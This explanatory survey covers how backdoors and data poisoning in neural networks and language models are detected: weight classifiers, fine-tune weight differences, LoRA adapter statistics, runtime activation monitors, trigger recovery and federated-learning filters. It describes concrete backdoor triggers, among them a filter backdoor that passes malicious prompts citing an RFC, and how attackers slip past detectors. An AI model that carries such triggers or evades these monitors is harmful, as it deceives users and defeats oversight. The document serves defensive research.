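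If this explanation is right, the difficulty of the task should matter as well as the size of the network, because a network that needs nearly all its weights for its main task has little room for anything else. Huster and colleagues found some support for this in their language models. On question answering, the hardest of the three tasks, their detector did better on two simpler architectures than on RoBERTa. They suggest that developers could make poisoning easier to spot by using models no larger than the task requires, but they haven't tested the idea.

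Reese and colleagues warn that other factors could explain part of the decline. Backdoors may be easier to detect in some architectures than in others, regardless of model size. Larger models also have more features for a classifier to choose from, so the classifier needs more training examples to avoid learning chance patterns.

The second problem can be severe. Suppose a defender has 60 clean and 60 poisoned models, and none of their weights is related to the poisoning. Each weight's AUC will still differ from 0.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.053. If the models have 10,000 independent weights, the 1,000 with the most extreme AUCs will all be at least 0.59 or at most 0.41. If they have 10 million, the cutoffs will be about 0.71 and 0.29. Those 1,000 weights would all look like fairly good detectors but fail on new models. Detection could therefore get worse as models get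 larger because the defender has too few reference models, even if the backdoors were no better hidden.

File size alone doesn't explain the differences between rounds either. The dataset totals imply that the average file grew from about 0.3 MB in the first reinforcement-learning round to 69 MB in the second, while the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.95. But the AUC was also 0.95 for the question-answering models of round 15, which averaged about 570 MB, and 0.75 for the object detectors, which averaged about 295 MB.

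Across the programme, methods that search for the trigger were arguably the most successful, especially as models grew. A trigger search also produces a candidate trigger that the defender can test, whereas a weight classifier gives only a probability. But trigger searches need far more computation than weight analysis. The summary statistics took between 9 and 50 minutes to evaluate all the models in most rounds, although object detection took 34 hours. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* suggests using weight analysis to screen models and a trigger search to check the suspicious ones.

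### A language model that reads weights

A classifier trained on poisoned models may learn only the attacks it has seen. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, tried to avoid this by training a detector without any backdoored models. Their detector is Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters. It receives the rows of a small network's weight matrices as if they were words, each labelled with the matrix it came from, followed by a question in English such as "Does this model have dead neurons?"

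The language model reads tiny transformers with one layer and about 2,000 weights, not counting the table that turns words into vectors. It was trained on about 4,400 of them. Some were normal and others had deliberate defects, such as neurons set to zero, added noise or an exaggerated attention layer. One defect is close to a backdoor, because it makes a network favour a certain class whenever a certain word appears. This weakens the claim that the detector had never seen anything like a backdoor.

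The researchers tested a suspect network by asking 13 questions and combining the answers into an outlier score. They used four types of backdoor and compared the language model's score with two simpler ones. One was the overall size of the weights, and the other measured the attention layer's value and output matrices, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

| Type of backdoor | Overall size, AUC | Attention score, AUC | Language model, AUC |
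|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the first position | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Same, trained to keep measured statistics normal | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger in the last position | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Same as the first, but trained in much more weakly | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The attention score was the best detector for the first type of backdoor, where the trigger is in the first position. The network produces its answer at the last position, so it has to carry the trigger's signal there, which strengthens the value and output matrices. A trigger already in the last position largely bypasses these matrices, and the score fell to chance. The score did no better on the weakly trained backdoors, though these typically worked only 40% to 90% of the time. The language model was less accurate than the attention score on the first type, but its AUC stayed above 0.74 on all four types.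 The mixed test set probably contained 50 backdoored networks, or only about a dozen of each type, in which case each AUC could easily be off by 0.08.

Kabra and colleagues also ran a test with only first-position triggers and got an average AUC of 0.93. At the threshold that caught 94% of the backdoored networks, the detector wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones.

It isn't clear how much the language model contributes. A simple linear classifier applied to its early layers already reached an AUC of 0.88, and the researchers did not train a smaller detector on the same defects for comparison. All the triggers were single words. The method would also need to compress the weights to work on networks larger than a few million parameters, because feeding in their full weight matrices takes too much compute.

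## What does comparing a fine-tuned model with its base reveal?

A detector that examines all of a model's weights has to find the backdoor among everything else the model has learned. If the suspect model is a fine-tuned copy of a public model, the weight difference, ΔW = W_suspect − W_base, contains only what fine-tuning changed.

The difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base's is usually tiny. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning of a small language model changed its weights by 0.06% to 0.11% of their norm. Subtracting the base weights therefore removed structure roughly a thousand times larger than the change that remained.

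### The singular directions of a difference

Suppose a base matrix has rows (5, 1) and (2, 4), and fine-tuning changes them to (5, 1.3) and (2, 4.4). The singular values go from 6.1 and 2.9 to 6.4 and 3.0, and a defender could learn little from the new values. But the change, ΔW, has rows (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.4) and singular values 0.5 and 0, so it has rank one.

The decomposition ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ gives each piece a strength σ, an input direction v and an output direction u. Here σ is 0.5, v is (0, 1) and u is (0.6, 0.8), so fine-tuning leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged and moves the output for (0, 1) by 0.5 along u. If fine-tuning had installed a backdoor in a real layer, v might be the direction representing the trigger, and u the signal the layer passes on in response.

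Ordinary fine-tuning also produces strong directions. To find out what they represent, *Watch the Weights* took the leading directions of three public chat models and ran a million conversations through each model. For each direction, it collected the conversations that matched most and least, and had another language model describe what they had in common. The descriptions mentioned emojis for 26 directions in Qwen, one in OLMo and two in Llama. Qwen also used emojis more often, in 50% of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

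Some fine-tuning data may leave no strong direction. About 2% to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data was political, but none of the model's directions had a political description.

Subtraction also misses any backdoor already in the public model, because both sets of weights contain it and it cancels. The defender therefore has to trust the base model.

### Classifying low-rank adapters

With a low-rank adapter, the product BA of the adapter's two matrices is already the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights, so the defender doesn't need to subtract one from the other. For a 1,536 by 1,536 weight matrix and an adapter of rank 16, A and B together contain 49,152 numbers, compared with 2.4 million in the full matrix, and BA has at most 16 non-zero singular values. People share many of these small files, so a quick test that needs only the file would be useful.

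Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built such a test from 20 numbers. They cite PEFTGuard, a 2025 detector that also applies a trained classifier to adapter weights, as the closest earlier work. Their own detector keeps the four matrices of the attention mechanism (query, key, value and output) separate, and computes five statistics for the change to each:

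- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all of them
- the entropy of the singular values
- the kurtosis of the individual entries

The third and fourth statistics, like the stable rank, measure how concentrated a change is. A concentrated change has a high share and a low entropy. The researchers expected a backdoor to produce a concentrated change, since a simple link from trigger to response needs few directions.

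A logistic regression combines the 20 numbers. For each of three model families, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the researchers trained the regression on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 100 new ones, half of them poisoned. It classified every test adapter correctly in all three families.

The test adapters were very similar to the training ones, though. They came from new training runs, but the poisoned ones used the same two trigger types and the same range of poisoning rates, 1% to 5%. The benchmark lists the training tasks for the clean adapters but not for the poisoned ones, so the classifier may have learned a difference between tasks as well as the effect of the poison. Also, zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is consistent with an actual false positive rate of up to about 6%.

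The choice of layer also mattered. In the standard setup, the adapter applies to the 21st layer, and the detector examines that layer. On a composite measure of how separable the two groups were, with a maximum of 1, the 21st layer scored 0.79 and the 9th scored 0.07. Many real adapters change every layer, so a backdoor could be in more places.

A defender also needs a new set of labelled adapters for each model family. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared a simplified set of statistics across 2,104 adapters and found that model family affected the statistics more than poisoning did. The most useful statistic was kurtosis for Llama, entropy for Gemma and the largest singular value's share for Qwen.

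In one case, where poisoned adapters made the model output "HACKED", the researchers could partly read what the backdoor did. They took the top singular direction of the change to Llama's attention output matrix and listed the 20 vocabulary tokens it favoured most. With clean adapters, no token beginning "HACK" made the list. With 5% poison, the first such token ranked about fifth on average, but with 1% poison, the list almost never included one. The classifier could still identify the adapters with 1% poison.

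### From 1.5 to 7 billion parameters

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested a much simpler statistic on adapters that turn Qwen 2.5 into a security filter. The filter labels prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack another model. The backdoor makes it label a malicious prompt as harmless when the prompt contains a citation of an internet standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones produced a backdoor that worked every time.

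These adapters change seven matrices in each of 28 layers, or 196 in total. For each matrix, the detector computes the root mean square of the entries in BA:

f = ‖BA‖ / √(rows × columns)

The final score is the standard deviation of f over the 196 matrices. It is high when some matrices change much more than others. Calculating it takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

The first experiment used 34 adapters, 4 clean and 30 poisoned. Every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one, for an AUC of 1.000, but the margin was narrow. Clean scores ran from 1.024 to 1.052 and poisoned ones from 1.062 to 1.119 (in units of 0.0001). Lelle had also tried 19 statistics on these adapters and reported the best, so results on other models are a fairer test.

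On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, with 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, the same statistic had an AUC of 0.645, and no other statistic exceeded 0.70. The larger model learned the backdoor from fewer examples, so a failure to install it doesn't explain the low AUCs. Fifteen poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 96%, compared with 31% for the smaller model.

The random seed now had a larger effect than the poison. In these experiments, the seed sets the adapter's initial weights, the order of the training data and the choice of examples to poison. The table compares the two effects in units of 0.000001.

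| Model | Average shift caused by poison | Standard deviation among clean adapters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 4.6 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.53 | 2.1 | 0.26 |

The shift shrank to about a ninth, while the variation among clean adapters roughly doubled. By training more clean adapters, a defender could measure this variation more accurately but not reduce it. Comparing the suspect with a clean adapter trained from the same seed might help, but the defender can't know the attacker's seed.

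The two experiments differed in how many poisoned examples the adapters were trained on. On the smaller model, every poisoned adapter had at least 15. On the larger one, nine of the 19 had only three, five or seven, and with three examples the attack succeeded 6% of the time. Including these weak backdoors may account for some of the fall in AUC, but it can't account for all of it. The larger model's three adapters with 15 poisoned examples had working backdoors, yet their average score was the same as that of the clean adapters, 61.3 in the table's units.

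Even on a single model, the threshold depends on the adapter's rank. When Lelle applied the threshold for rank 16 to adapters of other ranks, it missed every poisoned rank-8 adapter and flagged every rank-32 adapter, including the clean ones. The rank is listed in a file that comes with the adapter, so a defender can calibrate a separate threshold for each rank.

On a third model, Llama with 1 billion parameters, the same statistic had an AUC of 0.556, close to chance. Four other statistics had an AUC of 1.000, but there were only three clean and three poisoned adapters. With so few, a statistic unrelated to poisoning has a one in ten chance of separating the two groups perfectly, in either direction. About two of the 19 statistics would be expected to do so by chance.

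The two adapter studies appear to disagree about what a backdoor looks like. Lelle found that the size of the changes was the most informative clue and rejected the idea that a backdoor appears as a dominant singular direction. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size was the weakest clue and concentration one of the better ones. The studies' choice of clean adapters may partly explain the disagreement. Lelle trained all the clean adapters for the same task, so their sizes were almost identical and a 2% or 3% change stood out. The other study's clean adapters came from eight datasets, and the differences between tasks probably hid a change that small.

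Lelle's rejection is also too strong for the data. On the smaller Qwen model, the average entropy of the changes to the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately after attention, separated poisoned adapters from clean ones with an AUC of 0.917. The entropy was lower in poisoned adapters, as it would be if a backdoor made the changes more concentrated.

### Monitoring a model while it runs

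The adapter classifiers need labelled examples to learn how a poisoned file differs from a clean one. *Watch the Weights* avoids this need by monitoring the model's inputs. The defender computes the singular directions of the weight difference, then runs the model and watches for activations that align unusually strongly with one of them.

In each layer, the method takes the attention output matrix and the last feed-forward matrix, whose outputs are added to the model's running representation of the text. It subtracts the base model's version of each matrix from the fine-tuned version and keeps the top 20 output directions of the difference, which gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. For every token, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It records the highest and lowest similarity seen so far for each direction and flags any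 input with a similarity outside that range.

If all the inputs so far are harmless and come in random order, the newest of n inputs has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound drops below 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The actual rate can fall faster, because one unusual input may set records along many directions at once.

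*Watch the Weights* tested nine combinations of trigger and training method, most of them on models that other researchers had published. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests. In eight of the nine, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered prompts before the model began to answer. The false positive rate was at most 0.7% on ordinary conversations and 0.4% on exam questions.

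In the ninth combination, the monitor flagged only 27% of the prompts at first and 67% by the end of the answers. The researchers think detection was low because the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the conversations used to set the normal range. When they repeated the experiment with other words, the monitor did much better. A trigger made of common words could therefore be harder for this monitor to catch, but it could also set off the backdoor by accident.

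The method takes its directions from the weights, so they are the same whether the trigger appears in a third of the inputs or in none. By contrast, in one backdoored model, the main directions of variation in the activations separated prompts with the trigger from those without when there were 313 triggered prompts and 626 others, but not when there were only 10 triggered prompts. Spectral signatures have the same problem with rare poison.

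In this model, the twelfth-strongest direction of the attention output matrix in one early layer cleanly separated the triggered prompts. A monitor that kept only the strongest direction of each matrix would have missed it.

The defender still has to run the suspect model, and the monitor can only flag a trigger when somebody uses it. After a flag, the normal range widens to include the new value, so the monitor may not flag the same trigger again unless the defender acts on the first alarm. The defender could, for example, remove the component of the activations along the flagged direction before they reach the next layer, which moves the model's behaviour back towards that of the base.

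### Naming the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method uses the weight difference to look for the trigger without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning has taught the model to react to a certain word, the changes to the matrices that receive that word's representation should affect that word more than others. The method therefore measures how strongly the weight difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, which Khilar calls the token's salience.

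The defender first needs to know what each token looks like when it arrives at a layer. Its representation changes as it passes through the model, so the defender places each token after five neutral sentence openings, runs the trusted base model, and averages the inputs that the layer receives. For token k, call the result x(k). The salience is

s(k) = (1/m) Σ ‖ΔWⱼ x(k)‖

where the sum covers the m matrices that receive this input. In attention these are the query, key and value matrices, and in the feed-forward block they are the one or two matrices that come first. Khilar computes the salience separately for attention and for the feed-forward block in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which gives ten values for each token.

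Raw salience is misleading because it depends so much on the base model. The base model already responds more strongly to some directions than to others, and any fine-tuning tends to amplify the same ones. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the saliences of two unrelated clean fine-tunes. Subtracting the base weights doesn't remove their influence on what fine-tuning changes.

To correct for this, the defender collects several clean fine-tunes of the same base model and computes every token's salience for the difference between each pair of them. With five models there are ten pairs. If μ(k) is the token's mean salience over the pairs and d(k) is its standard deviation, the standardised score is

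z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / d(k)

To match these pairs, the defender also compares the suspect with a separate clean fine-tune instead of the base model. The following numbers are invented to show the effect of standardising.

| Token | Raw salience | Mean over clean pairs | Standard deviation | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| however | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| river | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
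| ledger | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 9.0 |

"However" has the highest raw salience, but that is normal for this base model. "Ledger" has the lowest raw salience of the three and by far the highest standardised score.

Finally, the method takes each token's highest score over the ten places and returns the top-scoring token that has at least three characters, all of them letters. It needs six clean fine-tunes in total and no poisoned models. The clean fine-tunes don't have to be trained for the same task as the suspect model.

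### Fourteen out of fourteen

In Khilar's experiments, small language models answer questions about capital cities. The user often suggests an answer, and the model learns to give the correct one regardless. One backdoored model has the trigger "Quartz ledger:". When the prompt starts with this phrase, the model agrees with the user's suggestion even if it is wrong. The tokenizer splits the phrase into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. A defender could then test the suspect model on phrases containing that word to confirm the backdoor.

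Khilar fixed the statistic, then tested it on triggers invented afterwards. The method returned part of the trigger for all eight backdoored versions of SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) and all six of GPT-2-medium, which is about the same size. These 14 models used six triggers, with two or three training runs for each. The method also succeeded on six versions of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, but Khilar excluded them from the count because the clean Qwen models answered at most 57% of the questions correctly.

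The training data included decoys to test whether the method was just finding any unusual prefix. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the decoys included "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which came with correct answers. But because the decoys reuse the trigger's words, "ledger" appeared in more training prefixes than "tally" or "Basalt" did. The high score for "ledger" could partly reflect how often it appeared.

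A control from an earlier trigger, "Zenith protocol:", suggests that frequency is only part of the explanation. In comparisons with the base model, "protocol" ranked 18,686th for an ordinary clean fine-tune, 107th for a control model apparently trained on the same prefixes but always with correct answers, and first, third and fifth for three backdoored models. Training on the word greatly raised its rank, and training the model to misbehave in response to it raised the rank further.

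The importance of standardising also varies more than Khilar suggests. Khilar describes it as the difference between recovering a trigger and recovering nothing, and in one comparison the method found all three triggers with standardising and none without it. But a table from the method's development shows that raw salience, measured against a clean fine-tune, found 11 of 12 triggers on SmolLM2 and three of three on Qwen. It found none on GPT-2 or Pythia, where the standardised score found them all. A defender can't know beforehand whether raw salience will work on their model, so standardising is still the sensible choice.

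### A trace is not the mechanism

A backdoor can keep working without the weight changes that reveal its trigger. When Khilar restored every scanned matrix to its original weights, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. Restoring whole layers from the beginning of the network removed the backdoor, but it took 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models. The trace of the trigger can also outlast the backdoor. One Qwen model lost its backdoor during further training on clean data, yet a trigger token still ranked first.

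Lelle found a similar mismatch in the adapters. Of the seven kinds of matrix, the feed-forward "gate" matrices grew the most in poisoned adapters, by 2.9%. Lelle then ran a poisoned model while replacing the outputs of certain matrices, four layers at a time, with those from a clean model. Replacing the gate matrices' outputs reduced the attack success rate from 73% to 10% at best. Replacing those of the "down" matrices, which had grown by only 1.9%, reduced it to 3%. This comparison used just one clean and one poisoned adapter, but it is another reason not to assume that the backdoor is where the weights changed most.

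A defender can use a recovered trigger token without knowing how the backdoor works. For six triggers, Khilar edited the early layers so that they no longer responded to the direction representing the token, and the average attack success rate fell from 100% to 10%. Deleting the token from every prompt reduced the rate to 5% without changing the weights. By contrast, on an earlier set of backdoored models, one further pass of training on clean data left the rate at 99%.

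Khilar's evidence comes from a single-author preprint that tested one artificial task and one kind of misbehaviour. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, far more than the 1% to 5% in the adapter study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. All the models had frozen token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. This made the test harder in one respect, because an earlier method looks for triggers in those embeddings. Khilar's method would miss a trigger made only of digits or very short words. Khilar also describes attackers who can defeat it and clean models that cause false alarms.

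None of the counted models had more than half a billion parameters. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion, raw salience ranked the trigger word "protocol" between 370th and 666th. Khilar did not run the standardised version at that size.

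## Can outlier tests filter poisoned updates when many parties train one model?

A defender who compares a fine-tuned model with its base needs clean models to show which differences are ordinary. In federated learning, the server can compare the participants' updates with each other instead. If n participants, such as phones or hospitals, each return an update uᵢ in a round, the server adds the average update to the current weights w:

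w_new = w + (1/n) Σ uᵢ

The server never receives the training examples, so it can't run spectral signatures or activation clustering on them. A single participant can also move the average of the updates anywhere by submitting a large enough update. The usual defence replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates.

### Medians and neighbours

Suppose five participants propose changes of 0, 3, 4, 5 and 20 to one weight, and the one who proposes 20 is malicious. The four honest changes average 3, but all five average 6.4.

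The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean both treat each weight separately. The median takes the middle value, which here is 4. The trimmed mean drops the m largest and m smallest values, where m is the number of malicious participants the server expects, and averages the rest. With m = 1, it averages 3, 4 and 5, which also gives 4.

Krum compares whole updates. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − m − 2 nearest others, and it keeps only the update with the smallest total. In the example, Krum uses each value's two nearest neighbours, and the totals are 25, 5, 2, 5 and 481, so it also returns 4. Multi-Krum repeats the selection and averages the chosen updates, which discards less of the honest participants' work.

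All three rules remove the influence of the 20, but they give 4 instead of the honest participants' average of 3. The participant who proposed 0 may simply have had unusual data, and the model will learn less from that data.

Krum can also miss a large change to a single weight. If two honest updates have a million independent weights with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between them is about 2 million. Moving one weight by 30 adds only about 900. A later rule, Bulyan, therefore takes a trimmed mean of each weight across the updates that Krum selects.

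### A small shift, repeated

Suppose 50 participants propose a value for one weight. The honest values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ten malicious participants shift theirs by 1. A value of 1 is not suspicious, because about six of the 40 honest values will be higher.

The average still moves by 10/50 = 0.2. In one round, this is barely more than the average's ordinary random error, 1/√50 ≈ 0.14. But the shift goes the same way every round, while the random errors are independent and partly cancel. Over 100 rounds, the shift adds up to 20, and the random errors add up to only about √100 × 0.14 = 1.4.

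The median is little better than the average. It moves by about 0.18 if the ten malicious values are as scattered as the honest ones. If all ten are exactly 1, it moves by about 0.32, further than the average does.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small, consistent shifts could defeat the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, even when all participants had similar data. An image classifier lost more accuracy with any of these filters than with plain averaging. In one backdoor experiment on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with each filter and 7% of the time with plain averaging. But plain averaging also failed in another experiment with larger shifts, where the backdoor worked every time.

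### Filtering along the top direction

A shift of one standard deviation in every weight looks small only if the server examines the weights separately. Over 10,000 weights, it puts the malicious mean √10,000 = 100 standard deviations from the honest one. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, use this in a spectral filter. ("Byzantine" participants are ones that may send the server anything at all.)

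The server picks a random set of weights, 10,000 in the experiments, because decomposing millions would take too long. Using only these weights, it computes an outlier score for each update, as in the spectral signature method, and removes the highest-scoring updates. The number removed depends on how many malicious participants the server expects. The server can repeat this with other random sets of weights and keep only the updates that pass every time. Finally, it averages the remaining updates.

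Tran and colleagues' separation lemma also applies here. When a fifth of the updates are malicious, the lemma requires the means of the honest and malicious updates to be at least √30 ≈ 5.5 standard deviations apart, so a distance of 100 is more than enough. This calculation assumes honest updates vary equally in every direction, which is unlikely in practice.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the participants malicious. The attackers knew all the honest updates and aimed to reduce the model's accuracy rather than install a backdoor. With the best of the earlier rules, the strongest attack lowered accuracy by 36.8 percentage points. With the spectral filter, the largest drop was 6.1 points, from an attack designed against it. Some malicious updates still passed, but only ones so close to the honest updates that they did little damage.

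This is less reassuring for backdoors, which only have to change the model's answers to triggered inputs. If the ten participants in the example shifted their updates by one standard deviation along a single direction, the relative variance in that direction would rise by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. That is far below the noise threshold from random matrix theory, which is √200 ≈ 14 for 50 updates and 10,000 weights.

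### When honest participants disagree

The spectral filter did much worse on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which participants have different writers' samples. Attackers who knew the honest updates reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%, while those who didn't know them lowered it by at most 12.7 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that honest updates in this dataset don't point in a common direction, so the filter can't reliably pick out the malicious ones.

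A filter can fail even when every participant is honest, because their data differ. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an extreme example in which about half the participants hold the value −1 and the rest +1. The average is close to 0, but the median and Krum return either −1 or +1. In the paper's experiment, 20 honest participants held different digits, and some digits were much rarer. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%, because the filters ignored the rarer digits.

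An attacker can exploit this without sending an unusual update. In another of their experiments, five of 25 participants used the simplest form of mimicry, copying an honest participant's update every round. This gave that participant's data too much influence. Accuracy still reached 92.7% with averaging, but it fell to 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum. A server might notice the exact duplicates, but their values come from an honest participant.

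Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates into small groups, averages each group, and passes the averages to the filter. If the server randomly pairs the participants holding −1 and +1, about half the pairs average 0, so the median of the pair averages is also 0. Averaging groups of s updates reduces the variance between honest groups by a factor of s.

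However, one malicious update can contaminate a whole group. With ten malicious participants out of 50, pairing could contaminate ten of the 25 groups, raising the malicious share from 20% to 40%. With groups of three, ten of the 17 groups could be contaminated, which is a majority. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that an unlucky shuffle may not reduce the differences at all, and proposes averaging each update with its nearest neighbours instead.

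When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr combined an early version of bucketing with their spectral filter on FEMNIST, the largest loss of accuracy from attackers who didn't know the honest updates rose from 12.7 to 79.1 points.

### Can the server use earlier rounds?

A shift too small to detect in one round may become detectable over many, because each participant's random noise averages out. With momentum, each participant sends a running average of its updates. Suppose the newest update has a weight of 10% and the previous running average 90%. The standard deviation of independent noise then falls from 1 to about 0.23, while a constant shift of 1 stays at 1. This puts the malicious participants about 4.4 standard deviations from the honest mean instead of 1.

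Momentum doesn't remove persistent differences between honest participants, because a hospital with unusual patients has them in every round. Researchers therefore combine momentum with bucketing or another form of mixing, as *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) describes.

Tests that use a participant's history also need that participant to return. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, includes a word-prediction task with 83,293 participants, of whom the server picks 100 per round. On average, each would take part once in 833 rounds, but the benchmark's attacks last only 300 rounds.

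Filtering is also harder when privacy protections hide individual updates. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) says that methods combining such protections with robust filtering work when participants have similar data but fail when their data differ.

### How the filters perform against backdoors

Dao and colleagues' image test used CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, ten of them malicious. The participants had different mixes of classes, and the server picked ten participants per round. In the gradual attack, which ran for 300 rounds, malicious participants submitted poisoned updates whenever the server picked them. In the one-round attack, they magnified their updates to replace the model. The table gives the attack success rate.

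| Rule | Gradual, fixed trigger | One round, fixed trigger | Gradual, optimised trigger (A3FL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% | 98.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% | 31.9% |

The trimmed mean stopped the magnified updates but not the gradual ones, and Krum did the reverse. Dao and colleagues explain that the magnified updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum tended to choose one of them. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect can't safely rely on either rule.

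Krum's good result against gradual attacks may not carry over to other settings. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) reports that Krum and Bulyan failed to reduce attack success even when participants had similar data, and did worse when the data differed. *FedBAP* (2025) also found that most of the defences it compared were much less effective when participants' data was less alike.

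In the benchmark's gradual attack with the fixed trigger, Multi-Krum found 83% of the malicious updates, and 83% of the updates it flagged were malicious. However, the researchers gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't have.

FLAME groups updates by direction, then limits their size and adds noise. It found only 11.5% of the malicious updates, and only 4.1% of the updates it flagged were malicious. In rounds with at least one malicious participant, about 15% of updates would be malicious on average, so flagging at random would have been more accurate. Honest participants were therefore more unusual than attackers by FLAME's measure.

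Catching most of the poisoned updates may not be enough either. Against another optimised trigger, IBA, Multi-Krum caught 82% of the malicious updates, but the attack still succeeded every time. The trigger worked on up to 60% of test images before the attackers sent any poisoned updates. It exploits features the model learned from clean data, so filtering updates can't remove that part of the attack.

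### Combining a filter with repair

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hammer and Anvil* that a defence should combine an update filter with fine-tuning of the shared model on clean data. The filter catches updates that are far from the honest average. Fine-tuning removes backdoors that changed the model only slightly, but removing stronger ones this way would damage the model. An attacker can therefore send updates that are close enough to the average to pass the filter but still create a backdoor too strong for fine-tuning to remove without damage. The researchers broke 13 existing defences this way, with one to four malicious participants out of 20.

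They then combined a filter with fine-tuning after each round. Their three best combinations withstood every test, even against an attacker who knew the honest updates and every setting of the defence. The idea that the two methods always overlap enough to stop every attack remains a conjecture.

The server also needs clean data. In the main setup it used 2,000 images, slightly fewer than the average participant had. Fenaux and colleagues suggest getting such data from public sources or volunteers. Dao and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a server has clean data, because federated learning is supposed to keep data private.

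*SCRUB-FL* moves the outlier tests to the participants' devices, where the data are. Each participant runs spectral signatures and activation clustering on its own examples, then trains a small image generator on the examples these tests flag. The server averages the generators but doesn't filter the updates. After training, the server uses the averaged generator to produce 1,000 suspicious images and teaches the model to give every label equal probability on them. It also uses 500 clean images to preserve the model's normal behaviour.

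The researchers simulated 100 participants with different mixes of data, and the server picked 20 per round. Between 20% and 40% of participants were malicious, and each of these had poisoned 30% of its data with small patches. The table averages results over three types of attack and three shares of malicious participants. FLTrust weights each update by how well it agrees with one the server computes from clean data, and Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean data.

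| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | Traffic-sign accuracy | Traffic-sign attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 98.4% | 96.2% | 99.1% |
| FLAME | 57.0% | 67.9% | 65.2% | 47.2% |
| FLTrust | 65.2% | 68.4% | 70.9% | 54.8% |
| Fine-Pruning | 72.7% | 8.7% | 42.4% | 9.8% |
| *SCRUB-FL* | 77.9% | 4.0% | 91.2% | 3.9% |

FLAME and FLTrust greatly reduced accuracy, and the backdoor still worked about half the time or more. The two methods that repaired the model after training removed most of the backdoor, but Fine-Pruning more than halved accuracy on traffic signs.

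It is hard to tell how much of the success comes from the outlier tests. On CIFAR-10, removing spectral signatures raised the average attack success rate only from 4.0% to 5.8%, and removing clustering raised it only to 5.3%. Removing spectral signatures did more harm to accuracy, which fell from 77.9% to 70.7%. The researchers didn't try the repair step with both tests removed, for example by training the generators on randomly chosen images.

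The 500 clean images also came from the test set, which may have inflated the accuracy figures. More importantly, the method assumes that malicious participants poison their data but otherwise follow the protocol, running the tests on that data and sending the server an honest generator. An attacker who controls the software on their device could submit a different generator, just as they could submit a different update.

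## How much is a flag worth when most models are clean?

A server that wrongly discards an honest client's update loses a little data. A wrong flag on a finished model can do more harm, because the buyer may reject a good model or damage it while trying to repair it. How often flags are wrong depends on the detector's error rates and on what share of the models it checks are poisoned.

Suppose a company screens 1,000 downloaded models, 10 of them poisoned, using a test with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The test flags 9 of the poisoned models and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so only about 15% of the flagged models are poisoned. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag about one clean model, and about 90% of the flagged models would be poisoned.

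The table gives the share of flags that are right for other mixtures, keeping the true positive rate at 90%.

| Poisoned models | False positive rate 5% | False positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 47% |
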